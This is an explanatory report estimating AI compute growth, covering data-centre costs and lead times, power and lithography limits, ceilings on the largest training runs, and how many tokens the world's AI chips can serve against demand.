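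At $50 billion per gigawatt, Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would cost $2.6 trillion a year. The 200 GW of chips that ASML's lithography tools might allow in 2030 would cost $10 trillion, almost a tenth of world output. Unless costs fall steeply, buyers would run out of money long before they reached that limit.

### Longer lead times

Money also takes longer to turn into chips as projects grow. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different scales:

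| Investment | Main requirement | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time rises by four to five years, or about one year for every tenfold increase in investment.

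Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which it said had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that longer lead times will delay this to around 2035.

A simplified version of the calculation gives the same date. Growing 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to tenfold, so each step of that size takes four months longer than the one before. If a step used to take a year, the next five take:

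16 + 20 + 24 + 28 + 32 = 120 months

Five steps bring $15 billion to about $770 billion, and they take ten years instead of five.

The delays add up only if investors wait to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next. Epoch AI expects them to wait because overestimating the returns on a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be so costly. It also assumes builders can't shorten the lead times much, though it acknowledges counterexamples such as Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days. It says the delay could be as short as four months per tenfold increase, in which case the simplified calculation gives 2032.

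So far, OpenAI has grown much faster than Epoch AI's trend. At $37 billion per gigawatt, its 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 was worth about $70 billion, which the trend would have reached only in mid-2027, even without delays. One reason is that the trend's $15 billion starting point was probably too low, since by the same measure OpenAI's 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 was worth $22 billion.

According to Patel, OpenAI signed large contracts before it had the money to pay for them, while Anthropic held back for fear of bankruptcy. He expected OpenAI to have more than 6 GW by the end of 2026 and about 12 GW a year later. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 12 GW would be worth $600 billion, which puts the trillion-dollar mark closer to 2028 than to 2035.

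Plans for individual sites support the argument better. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its data showed xAI's Colossus 2 reaching 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, and the largest site planned for the start of 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. For the trend to continue, the largest site would need 6.5 million by then. Companies may still announce or enlarge other sites, but a project of that size would have to be well under way already.

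### Whether power runs out first

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training runs before chips did. It estimated that US data centres could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW available for AI. Transmission lines take about ten years to build, new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

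Patel disagrees because he thinks data centres can generate their own power. The three makers of the most efficient gas turbines can supply about 60 GW a year, but developers can also use ship engines, truck engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to have its own generators. He argues that a data centre takes less than a year to build, while a chip factory takes two or three years.

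He also points out that the US grid is built for a few hours of peak demand each year. He estimates that data centres could use 20% of the grid's capacity, or about 200 GW, if batteries and backup plants covered those hours. That would require difficult changes in regulation.

Patel is right that the price of power won't stop anyone from building data centres. He says generators could cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, more than twice the price of an efficient gas plant, and still be worthwhile. That is $3.5 billion per gigawatt, or 7% of the cost of the data centre. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of an H100 from $1.40 to only about $1.50.

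How quickly anyone can install the generators is harder to estimate. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and swings in load. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and that the wait for a gas turbine is now about five years. The newsletter also reports that developers had proposed 70 GW of on-site power but were building only 5.6 GW.

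The plans have grown since then. By August 2026, the IEA had counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to US data centres, nearly the capacity of all the gas plants in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Most of the planned plants may never be built. Earlier in the year, the IEA estimated that on-site gas would supply 15–27 GW by 2030. That would cover between a sixth and a third of the 90 GW it now expects AI data centres to add, so most of the new capacity would still need the grid.

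The November outlook lists slow grid connections as one of several bottlenecks, alongside shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment, and forecasts that the shortages will last for years. Power is tightest in places such as Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, where planned data centres far exceed what the grids can support. The IEA says some of them won't be built.

Worldwide, chips seem to have been a tighter limit than power in 2026. Memory makers had sold out, and old H100s were becoming more expensive to rent. Rising rents alone don't prove that chips were the limit, since a shortage of power would also make working chips scarce. But if power had been the main limit, new chips would have been piling up in warehouses, whereas at CoreWeave, at least, installation times had fallen from months to weeks.

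This could change within two years. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will rise from about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 310 million at the end of 2028. Even if every new chip were as efficient as Rubin, the additions would need almost 90 GW of IT power, or about 100 GW with cooling, which is more than the IEA expects AI to add by 2030. Either power supply will grow much faster than the IEA expects, or growth in the number of running chips will slow.

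A single training run could hit a power limit sooner than the industry as a whole if all its chips have to be in one place. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1–5 GW by 2030, less than the 6 GW it projected such a run would need. Spreading the run over several sites would ease the problem. According to EPRI, Google has reportedly built training clusters that link data centres 15 to 50 miles apart. But sites that close together may still depend on the same regional grid.

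## From the world's supply to the largest possible training run

Even the best-supplied developer has only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and many of those chips are busy serving users or running experiments. Getting from the world's supply to the largest training run therefore takes two more factors:

chips in one run = running chips worldwide × developer's share × fraction used for the run

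The hardware formula then converts the chips into FLOP. The number of running chips is fairly well known, at about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 12 million if installation took two quarters. The other two factors are much less certain, and reasonable estimates of their product differ tenfold.

### One developer's share

In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that a single developer could have 10–40% of the world's AI chips. Its best guess for the largest share was 33%, based on Google. It thought Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e at the start of that year, out of 1.5 to 3.5 million worldwide.

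Newer estimates are much lower. The table shows how much computing power the five largest frontier developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each central estimate by 16 million.

| Developer | H100e | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
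| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.7 million | 4% |

If only 12 million H100e were running, OpenAI's share would be 15%. Epoch AI gives a range of 10–15%.

Much of the drop from 33% comes from a change in what Epoch AI counted. The 2024 figure treated all of Google's own chips as available to its AI developers. Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and it uses other chips to select advertisements and videos. Dividing a company's chips by the world total can therefore overstate its AI lab's share by a factor of two or more.

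### From a developer's chips to one run

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that a developer could put 80% of its chips into training. Its argument was that developers should spend about as much compute on running a model as on training it. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that is training this year's model with four units of compute needs only one unit to run last year's:

4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

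Multiplying by the 33% share gives 26% of the world's chips for a single run, with a range of 16–40%.

OpenAI's figures don't fit this argument. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that the company split it about evenly between inference and R&D (research and training). Slower growth can't explain the difference, because the formula gives 71% even at 2.5-fold growth. Serving users must have taken far more compute than training last year's models did.

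Most R&D compute doesn't go into the largest run either, which is a further objection to estimating runs from GPU counts. Reports in 2024 suggested that OpenAI would spend about $3 billion on training that year. At $2 per H100-hour, $3 billion would rent about 340,000 H100s for six months, but the first clusters of 100,000 H100s appeared only late that year. A run on 20,000 H100s for four months, closer to what developers could manage in early 2024, would have cost about $120 million, or 4% of the budget. Small experiments must have used most of the rest. Epoch AI also concluded that experiments took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and found the same pattern at other developers.

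In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated directly that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed computing power while in progress. The size of the largest clusters supports this estimate. In February 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster had about 200,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI, or 3% of the 6.7 million that chip companies had sold by then.

The table shows training runs that use three different shares of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Each run lasts 90 days and uses 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

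| Share of running chips in one run | H100e | Size of run |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (the 2024 assumption) | 4.2 million | 2.6e28 FLOP |
| 5% (all of OpenAI's R&D compute) | 870,000 | 5.4e27 FLOP |
| 2.5% (typical of the largest runs) | 400,000 | 2.5e27 FLOP |

The last row is the best guide to what developers will do, and it is within a factor of two of Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026. The middle row is more reasonable as a ceiling. A developer can pause its experiments for three months if a run matters enough, but if it turned away half of its paying users, it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips. Even 5% is optimistic in one respect, because many of the chips used for experiments are in small clusters that would be hard to join into one.

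The top row would require a much more concentrated industry, or a government that took over several companies' chips.

### How long the headroom lasts

Because the largest runs use so little of the world's supply, they can grow faster than the supply for several years. At current growth rates, the share the largest run needs doubles every year, so it would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to 20% in 2028 and 40% in 2029. Longer runs would delay the rise somewhat.

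The same arithmetic applies to developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. After that, the two companies' compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

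The headroom is shrinking faster than this in 2026. Outside forecasters expect each company to reach 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that this would roughly quadruple their computing power again, from a combined 2.9 million H100e to about 12 million. The world's running stock is on course to grow only 2.5-fold over the year, to about 40 million, so the two companies' share would rise from 18% to 29%. At those growth rates, a 20% share would double in a year and a half and reach 80% in three years.

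OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to reach 80%, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power and want much of it for themselves. They could get there only by renting chips from rivals. Anthropic made such a deal in 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Deals like this raise one developer's share without adding to the world's supply of chips, so a developer's compute can jump even when chip factories are sold out.

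Once the headroom is gone, a developer that wants to keep quadrupling its compute needs the whole industry's compute to quadruple too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would have to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing power. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect a sudden stop, though, because even flat spending would keep adding chips, and newer chips would keep improving.

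### The lowest ceiling sets the limit

Chips are only one of the things a training run needs. It also needs electricity, enough training data, and time for all the steps that have to happen one after another. A surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the lowest ceiling sets the limit:

largest run = the lowest of the power, chip, data and latency ceilings

Epoch AI used this rule in 2024 to estimate the largest training run possible in 2030. The ranges below are 80% intervals.

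| Input | Largest run it would allow in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |
| All four together | about 2e29 FLOP |

The rule is different when a developer can get the same input in two ways. The developer can choose the better one, so Epoch AI took the higher of the two ceilings for power. A single campus of 1–5 gigawatts would allow a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. A network of sites across the United States could supply 2–45 gigawatts, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

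The sites in the network must also exchange their corrections after every batch. This would take about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters over a link of 51 terabits a second, the capacity of one leading network switch in 2024. Only about 5 million updates would then fit into 300 days, which limits the run to 3e28 FLOP. But developers can install many switches and lay more fibre, at little cost compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected links about 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, so bandwidth is unlikely to stop a large distributed run.

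Power has the lowest ceiling, and a central estimate of it reproduces the overall result. Taking 26% of the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected to be available for AI in the United States gives 8 gigawatts. With chips four times as efficient as the H100, each H100e would need 425 W instead of 1,700 W:

8 GW ÷ 425 W ≈ 19 million H100e

19 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 6 months ≈ 2.4e29 FLOP

The limit set by chip supply is higher. Epoch AI's central estimate was 100 million H100e available for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP. If that is 26% of the world's stock, the total is about 385 million. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP needs only 16 million H100e, or 4% of that stock.

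The two ceilings are not entirely comparable, because the power estimate covers only the United States while the chip estimate covers the world. If developers can build large data centres in the Gulf states or elsewhere, the power ceiling rises and the gap narrows. The finding that power would run out before chips therefore depends partly on Epoch AI's decision to count only US power.

Both ceilings also use the same 26%, so an error in that number shifts both in the same direction. With 5% instead, the power calculation gives only about 5e28 FLOP.

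The supply of power looks larger now than it did in 2024, however. The chips sold by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts, and the International Energy Agency expects AI data centres to add another 90 by 2030, for a world total of 120. Giving 5% of that to one run leaves 6 gigawatts. After cooling, this would power about 15 million H100e of Rubin chips:

15 million × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 6 months ≈ 1.9e29 FLOP

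The result is almost the same as in 2024, but only because a much smaller share offsets a much larger supply. It also assumes that the average chip running in 2030 is as efficient as Rubin. Older chips would lower the result, and later generations would raise it.

### The data ceiling

To turn an amount of data into a ceiling on compute, you need to know how large a model the data can usefully train. Epoch AI used a rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which found that a given amount of compute produces the best model when there are about 20 training tokens for every parameter. Putting this into the model formula gives:

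compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Epoch AI estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, more than 30 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1:

0.3 × (500 trillion)² ≈ 7.5e28 FLOP

This is less than 2e29, so text alone wouldn't be enough under the Chinchilla rule. Epoch AI added the internet's roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens, based on one of the most compact ways of encoding images. This adds 440 trillion tokens, for a total of 940 trillion, and raises the ceiling to about 2.7e29. That is a 3.5-fold gain by Epoch AI's own formula, though it wrote that images and video would allow runs ten times as large. A tenfold gain would take about three times as much data as the text alone.

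The full range is enormous because nearly every input is uncertain. For the top of the range, Epoch AI assumed 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It then supposed that this stock doubles by 2030, that filtering for quality removes 80% of it, and that the model sees the remainder ten times:

6 quadrillion × 2 × 20% × 10 = 24 quadrillion tokens

Published estimates range from about 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, a factor of about 51. Compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so the size of the run varies by a factor of about 2,600.

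The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also doubtful. Developers often train smaller models on more data, because a smaller model costs less to serve to users. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and the model Nesov described for 2026 would use 123 per active parameter. At that ratio, 500 trillion tokens would support a run of only 1.2e28 FLOP.

If data runs short, developers can train a larger model on the same tokens, which still improves performance, though less efficiently. They can also have models generate data. Epoch AI speculatively estimated that generating the whole training set with an existing model that reasons step by step would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. Epoch left such synthetic data out of the ceiling.

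Reinforcement learning has made that omission more important, because it lets developers use compute to generate training data wherever a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. The data ceiling is therefore the weakest of the four as a limit on total compute. It applies best to training on human-written text.

### The latency ceiling

A language model's layers must run in order. Adding chips can speed up the work within a layer, but every step still takes a minimum time to start and to share its results.

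Epoch AI counted four matrix multiplications per layer. The forward and backward passes together make eight. On an A100, launching a multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and combining the results from several chips in the same server takes another 9.2:

8 × 13.7 microseconds ≈ 110 microseconds per layer

Larger models have more layers, and by the scaling rule Epoch AI used, a model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900. At 120 microseconds per layer, one update takes at least 0.11 seconds, so about 220 million updates fit into nine months. With 60 million tokens per update, the model could train on about 1.3e16 tokens, and the Chinchilla formula gives roughly 5e31 FLOP. Epoch AI rounded less and got 6e31 FLOP.

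Such a model wouldn't fit in one server, and messages between servers take longer. In Epoch AI's example cluster of 300 million H100s, the delay rises to 400 microseconds per layer and the ceiling falls to 7e30 FLOP.

The most important guess is the batch size, the number of tokens in each update. The figure of 60 million comes from speculation about GPT-4, and larger models can probably use larger batches. In Epoch AI's formula, doubling the batch size roughly triples the ceiling. The published range of 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP allows batches to grow with the model.

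Even the bottom of that range is 15 times the overall estimate for 2030, so the latency estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the overall one. Latency would start to matter soon afterwards if training runs kept growing fivefold a year, because a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would lead to one of 5e30 in 2032, which is above the bottom of the range.

### Slow growth doesn't make an input the limit

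The lowest-ceiling rule doesn't work for growth rates, because the input that grows most slowly is not necessarily the limit. A teaching calculator from Stanford makes this mistake. It starts with yearly growth of 45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, then picks the lowest and labels energy as the binding constraint. The page describes the calculator as a toy rather than a forecasting model, but the mistake is common.

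Suppose that there is enough power for 30 gigawatts of AI chips, but only 10 gigawatts of chips exist. If chips grow by 45% a year and power by 15%, chips remain the limit for as long as it takes them to catch up:

(1.45 ÷ 1.15)^t = 3, so t ≈ 4.7 years

For almost five years, extra power would not make a larger training run possible, even though power is growing only a third as fast. Growth rates show which input will eventually become the limit, but working out when also requires the current levels.

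AI used only a tenth of TSMC's advanced processor wafers in 2025, so AI chip production could grow much faster than wafer production for a time.

One part of a total can also grow much faster than the whole. In the 2024 power estimate, US data centre capacity grows by about 15% a year, the same rate as in the Stanford calculator. But AI started with only 3 of the 40 gigawatts, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by 47% a year, reaching 30 gigawatts by 2030. At 15% a year, AI would have reached only about 7 gigawatts.

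### When growth meets the lithography limit

Levels and growth rates together can show whether a ceiling matters by a given date. Patel's count of EUV tools implied that the world could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030. We can estimate when current growth would reach that limit by starting with the chips sold in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The chips in its sales data up to the end of 2024 have a total rated power of about 5.3 gigawatts, or 13 with the same overhead. That leaves 17 gigawatts for the chips sold in 2025.

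A different calculation gives nearly the same number. The world's stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, so it grew by about 13.3 million. Epoch AI used a ratio of 945,000 H100e per gigawatt for OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips. At that ratio, the added stock needs 14 gigawatts of IT power, or 16.5 with cooling.

Sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, but the power they need grows more slowly, because newer chips do more work per watt:

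gigawatts sold in a year = 17 × (2.5 ÷ yearly efficiency gain)^(years after 2025)

There are at least three reasonable choices for the efficiency gain. The long-run trend in rated efficiency is 1.28-fold a year. The largest data centres suggest a faster rate of about 1.43-fold a year, since their record computing power has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year) and their record power capacity every ten months (2.3-fold a year), according to Epoch AI. Rubin provides 2.5 times as much 8-bit computing power per gigawatt as Blackwell, which would be 1.58-fold a year if every two-year generation improved as much.

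| Yearly efficiency gain | Sold in 2026 | Sold in 2028 | Sold in 2030 | First year above 200 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28-fold | 33 GW | 127 GW | 483 GW | 2029 |
| 1.43-fold | 30 GW | 91 GW | 278 GW | 2030 |
| 1.58-fold | 27 GW | 67 GW | 168 GW | 2031 |

The middle row fits 2026 best, since Patel's figures for the United States imply that the world would add a little under 29 gigawatts that year. At the current growth rate, additions would therefore reach the lithography limit in about 2029 or 2030.

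This result depends on several assumptions:

- The computing power of new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, with no further slowdown.
- Each gigawatt of chips continues to need as many EUV passes as a gigawatt of Rubin.
- The tools don't get faster, and ASML delivers them at the pace Patel expected.
- AI gets all of the tools' output.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If AI got half of the output, the roughly 500 tools in place in 2028 would support only about 70 gigawatts of AI chips that year. The middle row has 91 gigawatts for 2028, so growth would reach the limit that year. Faster tools would make the date later again, but the middle row grows by 75% a year, so doubling the limit would add only about 15 months.

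Other forecasters expect something similar. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 as part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, divided yearly growth in the world's computing power into a 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency (computing power per area of silicon) and a 1.65-fold rise in chip production. If electrical power per area stays constant, 1.65-fold yearly growth from 17 gigawatts reaches 208 in 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that supply limits, mainly in EUV lithography, will slow the growth of AI computing power from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. It draws heavily on the AI 2027 forecast, so it adds little independent support.

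Before then, however, power and money are likely to be tighter limits than lithography. At $50 billion per gigawatt, data centres for the middle row's 2028 chip sales would already cost about $4.5 trillion.

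## How much AI use the chips can serve

Chips that aren't training models or running experiments mostly answer users' requests. You can try to estimate how many tokens they produce by counting FLOP. Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 64 billion operations. A GB200 rack, which links 72 Blackwell packages, has a peak speed of 7.2e17 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers:

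7.2e17 FLOP/s ÷ 64 billion ≈ 11 million tokens per second

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that such a rack could generate about 400,000 tokens a second in answer to prompts of ordinary length, 28 times fewer than the simple count gives. The simple count leaves out the work of reading the prompts and assumes that memory can always supply data as fast as the processors can use it.

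### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Engineers call the reading stage prefill. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the chips load the parameters from memory once and use them for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic is the limit. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens:

8,000 × 64 billion ÷ 7.2e17 FLOP/s ≈ 0.7 milliseconds

Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond. During prefill the rack also fills the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so the model doesn't have to process the prompt again.

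In the writing stage, or decode, each token depends on the one before, so the model has to produce them in order. For every new token, the rack reads the parameters from HBM again, along with the cache. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second:

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds per token

The arithmetic for one user's token takes less than a thousandth of that time. Decode speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth (the rate at which data leaves memory), and the processors are idle most of the time.

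Epoch AI's rule for both stages is:

time ≈ the larger of arithmetic time and memory time

The rule works because either calculating or loading data usually takes much longer than the other, and when the two times are close, the chips can do both at once. An earlier model in *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) also included network bandwidth and latency, which the rule ignores.

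### Serving many users at once

A rack can use each reading of the parameters for many users. Each user has a separate cache, however, and needs separate arithmetic. Epoch AI worked out the times for a batch of B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000:

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

Nearly all of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading the parameters 1,000 times, once per answer token. Providers can process the next users' prompts while the rack writes the current answers, so the time for the whole batch is again the larger of the two.

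| Users at once | Time for the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.3 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Going from 100 to 400 users more than triples the rack's output and barely slows anyone down. Above about 870 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing output. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 0.15 of the 0.92 seconds, so utilisation can't exceed 16%. Assuming the 40% typical of training would give an estimate more than double the rack's true output.

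The position of the step isn't exact even in theory, because Epoch AI puts the decode arithmetic at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one place but uses 0.5 in the total. At 0.3 milliseconds, the step would come at about 1,090 users, and the rack's maximum would be 770,000 tokens a second.

Providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass. Each correct prediction saves one read of the parameters. This roughly triples decode speed at a given batch size, but it doesn't help once arithmetic is the limit.

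### Calibrating the model

With these techniques included, the theoretical model gave 36 billion output tokens a second for all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then compared the theoretical model with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes as an independent benchmark of AI chips and the software that runs models on them.

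On average, the model had overstated measured throughput about fivefold. It fit the measurements best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a 5-millisecond delay at every step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time spent moving data between GPUs.

Despite the fivefold error, the world total fell only from 36 billion to 20 billion. The delay adds 5 seconds to a 1,000-token answer, which ruins the theoretical estimate for a small batch but matters little when thousands of users share it. For a large batch, the 65% matters most:

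667,000 × 65% ≈ 433,000 tokens per second

This is close to Epoch AI's calibrated 400,000 per GB200 rack. But the runs with the highest throughput used far fewer than 72 GPUs, so the estimate for a full rack goes beyond the measurements. In NVIDIA's published benchmark results, a full GB200 rack produced 486,000 tokens a second with DeepSeek R1, another mixture-of-experts model. That suggests the estimate has the right order of magnitude, although the model and prompts were different. The same kind of rack produced only 15,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, on a test that includes long documents. The choice of model and task can therefore change throughput about 30-fold.

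### Half a billion to 20 billion tokens a second

By the end of 2025, buyers had enough GB200 and GB300 chips for 48,000 racks. These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

48,000 racks × 400,000 ≈ 19 billion tokens per second

Epoch AI's own total is barely higher, even though a GB300 rack has 50% higher peak 4-bit performance than a GB200 rack. This is probably because both racks have the same memory bandwidth.

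The total depends heavily on prompt length. The table assumes 1,000-token answers, and the last column multiplies the output by the number of prompt tokens per answer token.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second | Prompt tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 64 billion |

From the shortest prompts to the longest, output falls 40-fold, but the total number of prompt tokens processed falls only 2.5-fold. Output drops mostly because the model has more to read for each answer. The rest of the drop comes from attention, whose total compute grows with the square of the text's length.

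The lowest figure is probably too low for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch AI treated every request as new, but an agent resends its earlier context at each step, with a little added. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, requests average about 27,000 input tokens and the median output is 150 tokens. The benchmark reuses cached work from earlier turns, so the chips process only the new tokens.

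Suppose the rack already holds the cache for an entire 128,000-token prompt, which takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. It then has to read those 4.5 gigabytes for each new token:

576 TB/s × 30% ÷ 4.5 GB ≈ 38,000 tokens per second

Across 48,000 racks, that is about 1.8 billion tokens a second, nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate, before accounting for delays or any gain from speculative decoding. Arithmetic speed limits long-context work if the model has to process the whole context from scratch, and memory limits it if the context is already cached.

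### Demand for tokens

Google said in 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that probably includes prompts. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI concluded that the Blackwell chips could serve all of this with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least for short and medium prompts.

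That conclusion may be too cautious, because it compares the 5 billion tokens a second with output tokens alone. If Exponential View's count includes prompts, the chips' capacity should too. That capacity would be about 65 billion tokens a second even for the longest prompts, so the world's use would take up less than a tenth of it.

So much spare capacity is hard to reconcile with the scarcity of chips in 2026. This is partly because many chips are busy with training and experiments, and providers need a reserve for peak hours. Leading models are also larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot does for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Moonshot sells close to cost. On those guesses, GPT-5.5 costs almost four times as much to serve. If GPT-5.5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters, like the model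 Nesov described for 2026, it needs 40 times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6, excluding attention.

Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from programmers. There are about 30 million worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests 14 million daily users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

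14 million × 1 million tokens a day ≈ 160 million tokens per second

14 million × 25 million tokens a day ≈ 4 billion tokens per second

Epoch AI rounds the range to 200 million–4 billion. The top figure assumes that every programmer who uses AI daily would spend up to Apple's highest limit, so it is better read as an upper bound.

### When demand would overtake supply

Both Google's token count and Exponential View's have grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI found that the chips' total computing power was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and modelled serving capacity as growing at the slower rate. At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about 2.9-fold each year (10 ÷ 3.4).

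At 25,000 tokens per prompt, the chips of late 2025 could write 6 billion tokens a second, 30 times the low estimate of programmers' demand:

(10 ÷ 3.4)^t = 30, so t ≈ 3.2 years

Starting from the high estimate of 4 billion, demand would catch up in less than five months. A shortage could therefore begin anytime from 2026 to early 2029, even if both growth rates hold.

The tenfold growth is a weak guide to how many chips users will need. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it comes from small models, such as those that might write search summaries. Longer prompts raise the token count even if the number of requests stays the same. Prices also changed over the same period, so cheaper tokens may explain some of the growth.

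Estimates of how fast AI has become cheaper vary widely. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 13-fold a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a quality-adjusted index of posted prices for thousands of models, which fell by only about half in a year.

Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens per task, which cancelled out the lower price per token. If token use grows tenfold, the work users get done may therefore grow far less than tenfold, but the chips still have to produce every token.

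Some signs of a shortage had appeared by May 2026. Anthropic had cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while everyday users move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents Epoch AI's separate index for inference, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones, so a chip needs enough memory to hold the context and enough bandwidth to keep rereading it.

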